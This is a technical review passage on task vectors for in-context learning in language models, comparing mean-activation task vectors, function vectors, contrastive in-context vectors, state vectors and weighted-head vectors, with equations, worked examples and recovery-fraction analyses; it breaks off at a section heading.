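# Optimized, multi-layer and mixture task vectors for in-context learning

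## Task vectors and the accuracy they leave behind

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Each example, called a demonstration or shot, pairs an input with its correct output. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations followed by a query, the input the model must answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query.

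In 2023 two research groups independently found that a single vector of a few thousand numbers can hold a good part of what the demonstrations contribute. They copied this vector, called a task vector, from the model's activations (the values a model computes while it processes text) during a few-shot prompt into its activations during a zero-shot prompt, and the model then did the task. The term was used earlier for directions in the space of a model's weights, but here it refers only to vectors in activations.

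*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on naming a country's capital under three conditions. Given only a query such as "France →", the model was right 17% of the time. With demonstrations before the query, as in "Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, France →", it was right 86% of the time. In the third condition, the researchers removed the demonstrations but inserted a vector from a few-shot prompt into the model as it processed the arrow, and accuracy was 84%. The model's knowledge of capitals is in its weights in all three conditions, but the zero-shot prompt doesn't show that the arrow means "capital of" rather than "language of". The vector supplies nearly all of that missing information.

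### The residual stream and the last token

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. In LLaMA 13B it has 5,120 entries and passes through 40 layers. Each layer reads it and adds to it:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

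Here $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Leaving aside a normalisation step, a head computes

$$a_{\ell j} = \sum_{i} c_i \, W_O W_V \, \mathbf{h}^{(i)}_{\ell-1}$$

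where $i$ runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The attention weight $c_i$ sets how much the head takes from position $i$, the matrix $W_V$ selects what it takes, and $W_O$ writes the result into the current position's stream.

The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position, which in the capitals prompt is the arrow after "France". The arrow's starting vector is the same with or without demonstrations. Any information about the task that the model uses to answer must therefore reach that position through attention heads, somewhere between the first layer and the last, which is why both groups looked there.

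### Reading the vector off a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model's first $L$ layers compress the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and the remaining layers apply $\theta$ to the query $x$. For a model $T$, this means $T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta(S))$, where $\theta$ doesn't depend on the query and $f$ depends on the demonstrations only through $\theta$. An ordinary run guarantees neither condition, because every layer can attend to both the demonstrations and the query. So the researchers split the run in two. They first gave the model the demonstrations, an unrelated dummy query and an arrow, and recorded the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. Then they ran the model on only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at layer $L$ with the recorded one. Blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query worked poorly.

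Putting a vector into a running model in this way is called injection. Some researchers replace the hidden state, as here, and others add a vector to it. The two methods are equivalent when the added vector is the few-shot state minus the zero-shot state, because adding it to the zero-shot state gives the few-shot state.

Hendel and colleagues chose the layer $L$ by trying the procedure at different layers and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a development set. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer whatever the model's size or number of layers. Across 18 tasks (letter manipulation, word translation, grammatical forms, factual lookups) and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, injecting the vector preserved around 80 to 90% of the few-shot accuracy. The zero-shot prompt alone reached 10 to 20%.

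In a further test, the researchers kept the demonstrations of one task in the prompt but injected the vector of another. With demonstrations of "next letter" and the vector for "to uppercase", LLaMA 7B gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. When the two tasks were past tense and gerund, the model performed the injected task 95% of the time. This is decent evidence that the later layers rely on the vector even when the demonstrations are available. However, all 18 tasks had one-token answers, and the researchers left open whether one vector could represent longer or more complex tasks.

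Most later work averages the hidden state over many prompts, which gives the mean-activation task vector. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the typical version, which averages the residual stream at the arrow tokens, at one layer, over several prompts for the same task. For example, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) averages over 100 prompts of 60 demonstrations each, injects each layer's mean state in turn into 100 zero-shot queries, and uses the mean from the layer with the highest accuracy as the task vector.

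### Building the vector from attention heads

A hidden state at the last position contains everything the model has written there, much of it unrelated to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to isolate the part that carries the task. They started with the mean state. Adding it at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, made the model produce antonyms for 24.3% of unseen words. They then looked for the attention heads responsible, in these steps.

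1. For each task $t$, run the model on 100 prompts of ten demonstrations each. Record the output of every attention head at the last token, and average it over the prompts to get $\bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$.
2. Take 25 prompts per task and shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, so that "Japan" may now stand next to "Cairo". Record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again, this time replacing the output of one head with its mean from step 1. The rise in the correct answer's probability is that head's causal indirect effect.
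4. Do this for every head, and average the effect over prompts and over the 18 tasks that GPT-J does well enough to be worth measuring. Keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest average.
5. For each task, add up the mean outputs of those heads: $v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$.

The sum $v_t$ is the function vector. In GPT-J, $\mathcal{A}$ contained 10 of the 448 heads. For larger models, it grew roughly in proportion to the total number of heads, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The selected heads are the same for every task, and only their mean outputs differ. These heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations ("Tokyo", "Cairo"), which fits the idea that they collect information about the task and carry it to the last position. Summing outputs from different layers makes sense because all heads write into the same residual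 stream.

Todd and colleagues added the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. When they tried adding it at every layer, it worked in the early and middle layers, but its effect dropped sharply in the late ones, after about layer 48 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. The drop suggests that later layers have to act on the vector before it has any effect, since a vector that merely pushed the model toward certain output words should have worked just as well near the end.

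On six representative tasks, GPT-J alone answered 5.5% of zero-shot queries correctly. Adding the mean hidden state raised accuracy to 9.5%, and adding the function vector raised it to 57.5%. The function vector reached 83.2% on capitals but only 19.7% on turning present tense into past. The tests used only queries that GPT-J answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so a vector's accuracy is the share of few-shot performance it recovers. The function vector also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J alone continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the capitals vector added it continues with Amsterdam.

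The 9.5% for the mean state seems hard to reconcile with the 72% that Hendel and colleagues' vector reached on capitals in the same model, GPT-J. But the experiments used different tasks, prompt formats and layers. One also replaced the hidden state, while the other added a whole second hidden state to it, which may well have overwhelmed the query's content. Small differences in method matter a great deal, and papers that report results for "the mean vector" are not always testing the same procedure. Both methods are still in use. For example, *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tries to build a function vector for understanding negated sentences.

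### The recovery fraction

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successful when its accuracy comes close to that of the few-shot prompt and exceeds that of the zero-shot prompt. To compare methods one needs to know how close. The recovery fraction measures the share of the demonstrations' benefit that the vector keeps:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{vector accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}{\text{few-shot accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

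A value of 0 means the vector does no better than the bare query, and a value of 1 means it does as well as the full prompt. For LLaMA 13B on capitals, the value is 0.67/0.69, or 97%.

Harder tasks look different. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, used Hendel and colleagues' method as a baseline for their own, which injects vectors at every layer. They tested Llama 2 7B on nine text classification tasks, among them the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news items and the type of answer a question calls for. The few-shot prompts had five demonstrations per class, except on one task where memory allowed only one. For the task vector, 32 held-out examples per task decided the layer. Averaged over the nine tasks, zero-shot accuracy was 58.13%, task-vector accuracy 66.16% and few-shot accuracy 76.37%, so

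$$\frac{66.16 - 58.13}{76.37 - 58.13} = \frac{8.03}{18.24} \approx 0.44$$

The vector recovered 44% of what the demonstrations had added, and more than half was lost.

This does not contradict the 80 to 90% that Hendel and colleagues reported, because they simply divided vector accuracy by few-shot accuracy. By that measure, Li and colleagues' baseline scores 87%. The simple ratio is only slightly misleading when zero-shot accuracy is near zero, as on most of the word-mapping tasks. But on classification, where guessing between two labels is already about 50% accurate, it greatly overstates the vector's effect.

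The recovery fraction can also be misleading on single tasks. The vector recovered 71% on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics and 8% on recognising emotions in dialogue. On film-review sentiment the fraction is negative, because the vector did slightly worse than the zero-shot prompt (81.44% against 83.00%). On telling subjective from objective sentences, the few-shot prompt beat the zero-shot prompt by about one point and the vector beat the zero-shot prompt by seven, so the fraction is above 600%. When demonstrations hardly help, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction means little. It is safer to average the accuracies over tasks before dividing, as above.

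### Known weaknesses

The most obvious problem is choosing the injection layer. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes the extracted hidden state as highly sensitive to where it is injected. On Llama 3.1 8B, across seven datasets, injecting at the middle layer gave 37.8% accuracy for the extracted hidden state and 37.3% for the function vector, compared with a little under 80% for the few-shot prompt. Finding a better layer requires a sweep with labelled examples beyond those in the prompt, so a method meant to need only a handful of demonstrations also needs a small validation set.

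The function vector removes part of this problem but introduces another, which is how to choose the heads. Todd and colleagues score each head separately, and Yang and colleagues object that this ignores how heads depend on one another. If two heads each carry half of the information the model needs, restoring either one alone barely raises the probability of the right answer, so both score low and are left out. The number of heads is also a judgement. In GPT-J, accuracy levelled off at around ten heads for most tasks but kept improving with more for a few. Every selected head also gets full weight, and the rest get none.

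Both methods also tend to fail when the model does not work out the task from the demonstrations, because they only copy what it computes while processing the few-shot prompt. Todd and colleagues guarded against this by averaging only over prompts that the model answered correctly, and by ranking heads only on tasks where ten demonstrations beat always guessing the most common label. In Hendel and colleagues' results, the vector occasionally does better than the demonstrations. For example, LLaMA 13B scored 100% on "next letter" with the vector and 94% with the demonstrations.

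There are four main explanations of the shortfall. The most conservative is that one direction in activation space encodes the task, but a plain average gives a noisy estimate of it, mixed with traces of the prompts' particular words and format. Another is that the task is spread over many heads, layers and demonstrations, so a vector from any one place can hold only part of it. Yang and colleagues think the mistake is extracting the vector at all, and that it should instead be trained by gradient descent on labelled queries, so that it doesn't depend on what the model computed from its demonstrations. The most pessimistic explanation is that no fixed vector can suffice, because the shift a hidden state needs depends on the query. The closest evidence for this comes from Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They argue that an injected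 vector acts like a single demonstration, and found that it fails on a class of one-to-one mappings too complex for one demonstration to convey.

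## The case for a single direction: contrastive pairs and averaged states

If a model encodes a task as one direction in its activations, then a mean-activation task vector loses accuracy because it estimates that direction imprecisely. Averaging over prompts reduces the influence of each prompt's particular words, but it can't remove the effect of the format that all the prompts share. On this view, the remedy is a cleaner estimate. One way to get it is to subtract the activations of two texts that differ only in the wanted property, so that the rest cancels. Another is to average more states that share the task and little else.

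There is some evidence that models map related inputs to similar hidden states. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the questions "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" produce almost the same hidden state at layer 24, though they share few words. The paper's results also suggest why a plain average might work poorly. Task vectors from arithmetic prompts clustered first by the number of digits in the examples, and only within those clusters by whether the task was addition or subtraction. If format separates the vectors more than the task does, a large part of each vector encodes the format.

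### How an in-context vector works

*In-context Vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses subtraction to find the main direction of difference between the activations of paired texts, called an in-context vector, and tests it on detoxifying text, changing its style and role-play. Several members of the group reused the procedure in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also gives a reason to expect that adding a vector could imitate a prompt.

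When a prompt precedes a query, an attention head divides its attention between the two. Let $\mathbf{h}_p$ be the head's output if it could attend only to the prompt, and $\mathbf{h}_q$ its output if it could attend only to the query. The actual output is

$$(1-w)\,\mathbf{h}_p + w\,\mathbf{h}_q = \mathbf{h}_q + (1-w)(\mathbf{h}_p - \mathbf{h}_q)$$

where $w$ is the share of attention on the query. So the prompt's effect amounts to a shift, added to what the head would have produced without it. If that shift were about the same for every query, one could compute it once and add it by hand. The equation doesn't guarantee this, since both $w$ and $\mathbf{h}_p$ change with the query. Whether one fixed shift is good enough is an empirical matter.

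The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect $m$ pairs of texts, each with a negative and a positive member. For detoxification the negative is a rude sentence and the positive is a clean rewrite.
2. Run the model on every text and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer. Join these states end to end into one long vector $\mathbf{h}(X)$. For Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, it has 131,072 entries.
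3. Subtract within each pair: $\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{h}(X_i^{\text{pos}}) - \mathbf{h}(X_i^{\text{neg}})$.
4. Find the unit vector $\mathbf{v}$ that maximises $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{d}_i)^2$. This is the first principal direction of the differences, the one along which the pairs differ most.
5. Cut $\mathbf{v}$ back into its per-layer pieces. While the model processes a new query, add $\alpha$ times each piece to the hidden state of every token at that layer, then rescale the result to its original length.

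The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The rescaling keeps the later layers from receiving states much larger than the ones they normally process.

To see what the subtraction does, suppose each hidden state has only two entries, the first tracking politeness and the second tracking something irrelevant, such as sentence length.

| Pair | Rude text | Polite text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4) | (4, 5) | (3, 1) |
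| 2 | (0, 6) | (3, 5) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 5) | (5, 5) | (3, 0) |

The mean of the polite texts is (4, 5). That vector points more towards length than towards politeness, and this is the sort of thing a plain average gives you. With the differences, the quantity in step 4 is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(3v_1+v_2)^2 + (3v_1-v_2)^2 + (3v_1)^2\right] = 9v_1^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}v_2^2$$

For a unit vector, this is largest at $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$, which is pure politeness. If a query token has state (0, 4) and $\alpha = 3$, adding the vector gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Rescaling to the original length of 4 gives (2.4, 3.2). The state has become more polite, but its second entry has dropped from 4 to 3.2, so the injection has also weakened part of the original state.

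Because the projections in step 4 are squared, $(-1, 0)$ scores as well as $(1, 0)$, and the wrong choice would make the model ruder. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for this kind of intervention, checks that the positive texts project further along $\mathbf{v}$ than the negative ones do, and flips $\mathbf{v}$ if they don't.

The other detail is that standard principal component analysis first subtracts the mean from the data. In the example, that leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and the principal direction becomes sentence length. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the general point that if every pair differs by the same vector, the mean of the differences recovers it exactly. Principal component analysis instead returns the direction in which the differences vary most, which may be a different one. So it's not clear that the principal direction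 was ever a better choice than the plain mean difference. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* adapted the idea to ordinary input-output demonstrations, and when it applied principal component analysis to the joined states of all layers, as in step 2, the resulting vectors performed close to chance.

### Detoxification and the strength dial

The method works well for shifting the tone of a text. On ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences, Chytas and Singh report toxicity scores for Llama 2 7B of 71.6 with no intervention and 66.8 with few-shot prompting. LoRA, a common parameter-efficient fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters while the model's own weights stay fixed, lowered the score to 49.9, and the in-context vector lowered it to 39.5. On ROUGE, which measures how much a rewrite overlaps with a reference text, few-shot prompting scored 74.2, the in-context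 vector 66.0 and LoRA 57.3. Few-shot prompting may have scored highest only because it changed the text less.

The in-context vector has a recovery fraction above 600%, meaning it provides more than six times the benefit of the demonstrations. This is possible because the vector's strength is adjustable, and increasing it can push the model further than any prompt did.

The reasoning paper uses this directly. Its pairs put the same maths problem behind two instructions, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for a direct answer. The researchers generated answers with the direction applied at 20 different strengths and took a majority vote. On three maths and science benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.0%, against 52.6% for a vote over the same number of ordinary answers. Some of this gain probably comes from the extra variety among the answers. The result does show that the direction's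 effect can be adjusted continuously, but the direction controls how the model works through a problem, and the same setting applies whatever the answer is.

Chytas and Singh's own method complicates the argument for pairs. They averaged the hidden states of toxic texts at layer 16, without using any clean texts, and subtracted that average from every token. Toxicity fell to 37.7, slightly below the in-context vector's score, with a ROUGE of 61.3. For toxicity at least, most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the contrast with clean texts.

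### In-context vectors against function vectors

Function vectors and in-context vectors had been tested on very different tasks, which made the published results hard to compare. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on the same six tasks, mostly with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Four tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising a word) had exact answers, and an output counted as correct if its first word matched the answer. The other two required a change in behaviour, either detoxifying a sentence or turning a negative review into positive text, and separate classifiers judged the outputs.

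The researchers built the function vector from the 20 attention heads with the largest causal effect and added it at layer 11 of 32. They added the in-context vector at all layers and all positions. For the exact-answer tasks, an example such as "Q: France A: Paris" has no natural opposite, so they made negative examples by replacing the answer with a random string of one to five words.

Function vectors performed best on all four exact-answer tasks, in every prompt format tested, while in-context vectors performed best on both behaviour tasks. The table gives scores for three of the tasks. Its in-context vectors were built from pairs in the question-and-answer form just described.

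| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word (correct) | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Detoxify a sentence (rated safe) | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Make a review positive (rated positive) | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

On the behaviour tasks, the function vector did worse than no vector, though its detoxification score had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

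The in-context vector scored high in the table, but its detoxified text was often barely readable. One output only repeated the answer marker "A:". The share of distinct words in the output fell from 83% to 47% on detoxification and from 97% to 76% on reviews. The researchers didn't grade the most repetitive outputs, so the scores overstate how well the vector worked. When they went back to plain pairs of a toxic and a clean sentence, as in the original method, the text became much more fluent and the steering somewhat weaker, but the in-context vector still beat the function vector on both tasks.

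On capitalisation, the format of the pairs had the opposite effect. The in-context vector scored 25.9% with pairs in the original style, slightly below the unaided model, and 66.5% with question-and-answer pairs. Brumley and colleagues conclude that in-context vectors overfit to the style of the texts used to extract them. The choice of texts also mattered, since two vectors built from the same number of review pairs and applied at the same strength could have very different effects.

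The comparison slightly favoured the in-context vector. For each task, the researchers tried a range of strengths and numbers of pairs for it and reported the best result, but they used the function vector without tuning it because varying its strength produced incoherent text. This makes the function vector's better results on exact answers more convincing, and the in-context vector's better results on behaviour less convincing. Moving the function vector to a later, middle layer improved its average behaviour score by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21%, so better tuning might close some of the gap. The evidence also comes from a workshop paper with only six tasks, so the split between exact answers and behaviour is a good hypothesis rather than an established rule.

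Brumley and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the split. Function vectors did well on tasks where a few heads had a large causal effect, such as capitals, and badly on tasks where no head had much effect, such as detoxification. If no small set of heads is responsible for a polite tone, summing the outputs of a small set of heads won't produce one.

### Why a style direction may not carry an exact mapping

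A fixed vector can do more than move every output in the same direction, such as towards politeness. Function vectors are fixed, yet they do well on capitals, where "France" must give "Paris" and "Japan" must give "Tokyo", because the vector only has to trigger the right lookup in the later layers. Whether a vector made from paired texts can do the same depends on whether the contrast between the texts contains that trigger.

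The contrastive procedure may not capture the task, because it records the state of the last token of each text. In a polite sentence, that state plausibly reflects the tone of the whole sentence, which is what the experimenter wants. In "Q: France A: Paris", the last token is the answer, and by then the model has finished the lookup and is predicting what follows "Paris". The difference between this state and that of a text ending in a random word may mostly encode that the answer was sensible, or that it was a city. A function vector comes from the position just before the answer, where the model still has to produce it.

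Injecting at every position makes this problem worse. In the two-dimensional example, rescaling shrank the second entry from 4 to 3.2. If that entry had helped to distinguish "France" from "Finland", a small loss at every token and every layer could lead the model to the wrong answer. Small losses matter less when the task is to rewrite a sentence politely, because many outputs are acceptable, than when it is to name a capital city, which has one correct answer.

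Results on other exact tasks are also poor. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) tested in-context vectors on regression, where a small model must predict a number from numerical examples. At the strength normally used for language, the model did slightly worse with the vector than without it, and raising the strength from 0.1 to 1.5 mostly just limited the drop in performance. In *LIVE*, Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that vectors extracted from demonstrations did not work for questions about images, and trained a vector instead.

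Some mappings may be out of reach for any single vector, however well it is extracted. Dong and colleagues treat an injected vector as one demonstration and derive such a limit in a simplified model, where in-context learning amounts to estimating a matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into its output $y = Wx$. One demonstration yields a rank-one matrix, $W = \mathbf{u}\mathbf{r}^\top$ for two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{r}$, so every output is a multiple of $\mathbf{u}$. Some mappings must also run backwards, such as swapping the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". Such a mapping requires $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$, so $x$ and $y$ are both multiples of $\mathbf{u}$, and $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Then $y = Wx = cWy = cx = c^2y$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings that one demonstration can convey are therefore copying and negation.

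The tests on LLaMA 7B fit this surprisingly well. Given ten demonstrations, the model swapped the case of letters 100% of the time, but with the task vector it did so only 55% of the time, usually finding the right letter and then guessing the case. On a mixture of "go → going" and "going → go", few-shot prompting scored 80% and the vector 41%. The vector did well on copying (98%) and fairly well on antonyms (73%, against 83% for few-shot prompting), the task one would expect to resemble negation. The proof concerns a much simpler model than LLaMA, and few-shot prompting was also weak on some two-way tasks (54% for English and French), but the pattern of successes and failures is specific enough to be decent evidence.

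### The state vector

The other way to get a cleaner direction is to average better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, build on the fact that a few-shot prompt contains many arrows, or separator tokens. In "Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, France →", the model must predict the answer at each arrow, so each arrow's activations should reflect the task shown by the demonstrations before it. The mean-activation task vector uses only the last arrow's activations.

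The state vector $\mathbf{V}_i$ is the list of attention outputs at the $i$-th arrow in the first $L$ layers. To use a state vector, the researchers run the model on a zero-shot query and replace the attention outputs at the query's arrow in those layers with the stored ones.

Without further processing, the state vector method is equivalent to Hendel and colleagues' method. The arrow always starts from the same vector, so restoring its stored attention outputs gives the MLPs the same inputs as in the original run. The MLPs then compute the same outputs, and the hidden state after layer $L$ is the same too. The advantage of the state vector is that one can modify the attention outputs before putting them back. The result is still one fixed hidden state at layer $L$, whatever the query, so the state vector is a fair test of the single-direction view even though it contains attention outputs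 from many layers.

The inner averaging step replaces the last state with the mean of several:

$$\bar{\mathbf{V}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{V}_i$$

The state at the arrow after "Japan" should contain the task plus a trace of "Japan", and likewise for "Egypt". Averaging the states keeps what they share. With ten demonstrations, the researchers averaged only the last seven states, because the early arrows follow too few demonstrations for their states to be very useful.

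The momentum step uses the changes in the state along the prompt. The difference $\mathbf{E}_i = \mathbf{V}_i - \mathbf{V}_{i-1}$ is meant to measure the influence of one more demonstration. The method combines these differences into a running total, which keeps half its value each time a new one is added so that older differences count less, and adds this total to $\bar{\mathbf{V}}$.

They tested both steps on 12 tasks similar to those used by Todd and colleagues, with ten demonstrations and five random seeds, and used held-out examples to choose $L$ for each task. The recovery fractions below are calculated from Li and colleagues' average accuracies.

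| Method | Llama 2 7B | Recovery | GPT-J | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 0.2% | | 5.2% | |
| Function vector | 44.7% | 54% | 37.4% | 47% |
| Task vector (last arrow) | 69.4% | 83% | 41.4% | 53% |
| State vector, averaged | 76.0% | 91% | 47.8% | 63% |
| State vector, averaged with momentum | 76.3% | 92% | 49.7% | 66% |
| Few-shot prompt | 83.1% | | 73.1% | |

Averaging adds six to seven points of accuracy on both models with almost no extra computation, since all the states come from a single pass over one prompt. It also makes accuracy much more stable across seeds. On matching landmarks to countries, Llama 2 7B scored 57.8% with the task vector and 81.0% with the averaged state vector, while the standard deviation across seeds fell from 26 points to under 2. On naming a person's occupation, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 42.7% and the standard deviation fell from 15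 points to 4.

This would be expected if the ordinary task vector is a noisy estimate of a stable quantity. The researchers also found that changing the dummy query affected the results more than changing the demonstrations, which suggests that the query word is a major source of the noise. But the task vector in this comparison comes from one prompt, while much other work averages over as many as 100. Averaging across prompts also reduces the influence of any one dummy query and might recover much of the same gain, though the paper doesn't test this.

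The vector also worked outside the arrow format. When asked in plain English which instrument a musician played, Llama 2 7B answered correctly 9% to 25% of the time without the vector, depending on the wording, and about 67% to 70% of the time with it. But when the demonstrations also stayed in the prompt, the best state vector raised few-shot accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers also merged vectors from up to 100 demonstrations. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* later re-ran the method but added the stored activations to the model's own, whereas the original method replaces the model's activations with the stored ones.

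### Is the gradient-descent analogy needed?

The term "momentum" comes from neural network training, where gradient descent improves a model's weights in small steps and momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Li and colleagues use the term because they regard the state vector as something like a set of partly trained weights, with each demonstration as one training example.

The argument starts from an attention layer with the softmax removed (the operation that turns raw attention scores into weights that sum to one). The output at the arrow then becomes

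$$\mathbf{a} \approx \Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V\mathbf{x}_i)(W_K\mathbf{x}_i)^\top\Big)\,\mathbf{q}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ are the hidden states of the demonstration tokens, $W_V$ and $W_K$ are two of the layer's matrices, $\mathbf{q}$ is the arrow's own attention query, and $W_0$ is what remains when there are no demonstrations. Compare one step of gradient descent on a simple linear layer $\mathbf{y} = W\mathbf{x}$. It changes $W$ by $\sum_i \mathbf{e}_i\mathbf{x}_i^\top$, where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the error signal for example $i$ multiplied by the step size. The two sums have the same form. If one reads $W_K\mathbf{x}_i$ as a training input and $W_V\mathbf{x}_i$ as its error signal, the demonstrations have "trained" the layer.

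The second reading is the weak point because nothing in the derivation makes $W_V\mathbf{x}_i$ an error. It isn't the gradient of any loss function, and any sum of products of two vectors would match the formula equally well. The researchers also store and average $\mathbf{a}$, the layer's output for one particular arrow, rather than the matrix in brackets that serves as the weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the definition rests on specific assumptions and lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation.

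Their own ablation counts against treating state vectors literally as trained weights. If state vectors behaved like weights in training, other standard optimisers should also improve them. Zero-shot accuracy was 52.9% for the task vector and 65.2% with momentum, but when the researchers replaced momentum with other optimisers, it fell to 11.7% with Adagrad, 0.8% with RMSprop and 6.7% with Adam. They take this as a sign that state vectors differ from trained weights. They didn't search the optimisers' settings exhaustively, so a smaller step size might have avoided the collapse. All three optimisers divide each entry of a step by the recent size of that entry's changes. This is harmless in training, but it distorts the direction of a state vector, which the method depends on.

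The momentum step can be described more simply as extrapolation. It takes the average of the states and moves it in the direction they have recently been drifting. In the standard form, each update halves the running total and adds the newest difference between successive states, so the differences largely cancel. With seven states, the final vector is a weighted sum in which the last state has weight 1.14, the one before it −0.36, the one before that −0.11, and the four oldest have small positive weights that bring the total to one. When the researchers plotted state vectors in two dimensions, those from the same position in the prompt clustered together, and the clusters moved steadily as the position increased. Such a drift is enough to make extrapolation help a little, whether or not anything resembling training causes it. The paper lacks a fair control, which would be an ordinary weighted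 average that favours later arrows.

Most of the gain can be explained without the analogy to gradient descent. On Llama 2 7B, plain averaging accounts for 6.6 of the 6.9 points gained over the task vector, and momentum for 0.3. On GPT-J, averaging adds 6.4 points and momentum 1.9. The benefit of averaging follows from assuming that several noisy readings of one quantity are better than one. In preliminary experiments, applying momentum directly to the plain task vector brought no average improvement, which makes sense if extrapolating from noisy states amplifies the noise.

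The gap that remains after averaging is harder for the single-direction view to explain. On GPT-J, the best state vector still loses about a third of what the demonstrations add. On three tasks with Llama 2 13B, it reaches 57.4%, against 72.2% for the few-shot prompt. Averaging more than seven states from one prompt might narrow the gap. But on several tasks the gap was wide even though the deviations across seeds were small, so noise that varies between runs can't explain it. On antonyms with GPT-J, for example, the averaged vector scored 33.4%, with a deviation of 2 points, and few-shot prompting scored 59.2%.

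## The case for a distributed task: selecting and weighting attention heads

The gap that averaging leaves may exist because the task is spread across the model. On this view, many attention heads each write part of the task into the residual stream, and each demonstration supplies part of it. A function vector would then omit what the unselected heads contribute and weight the selected heads equally, even though some matter more than others.

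Weighting all heads equally can leave information about the prompt's format in the task vector. Suppose head A writes (2, 1) on average and head B writes (1, 3), where the first entry tracks the task and the second tracks the format. Their sum is (3, 4), which contains more format than task. Weighting A by 3 and B by −1 instead gives (5, 0), which contains only the task. Selecting heads without weighting them cannot produce this vector.

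### One trained weight per head

*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* builds a vector in this way. The paper's name for it is "learnable task vector", but "weighted-head task vector" separates it from vectors that researchers train without using any heads. For task $t$ and layer $\ell$, it is

$$v^t_\ell = \sum_{j} \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$ is the mean output of head $j$, as in a function vector. The weight $\omega_{\ell j}$ is a trained number that can be negative. The researchers add $v^t_\ell$ to the hidden state after every layer $\ell$. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, so there are 448 weights.

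Each layer receives only the outputs of its own heads, whereas a function vector is the sum of outputs from heads across the model, added at one layer. The researchers considered giving every layer its own weights for all the heads, but rejected this because it would take too much computation. They also argue that the hidden state already contains the outputs of earlier layers, and that adding the outputs of later heads would go against the order in which the model computes.

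The model's own weights stay fixed during training. The researchers train only $\omega$, and they do so on prompts from which the model can't work out the task. If the demonstrations were intact, the model could answer without the vector, and the training signal would say little about whether the vector carries the task. So they shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations and minimise

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}}\left[-\log \tilde{M}\left(y \mid \tilde{p};\, v^t_1, \dots, v^t_L\right)\right]$$

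where $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ is the correct answer to its query, and $\tilde{M}$ is the probability the model gives that answer with the vectors added. At each step, they run 100 correctly labelled prompts of five demonstrations to get the average head outputs, add the weighted sums while the model processes a batch of shuffled prompts, and adjust the weights by gradient descent. They prepared 10,000 samples for each language task and trained for about 120,000 steps.

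### Results on language tasks

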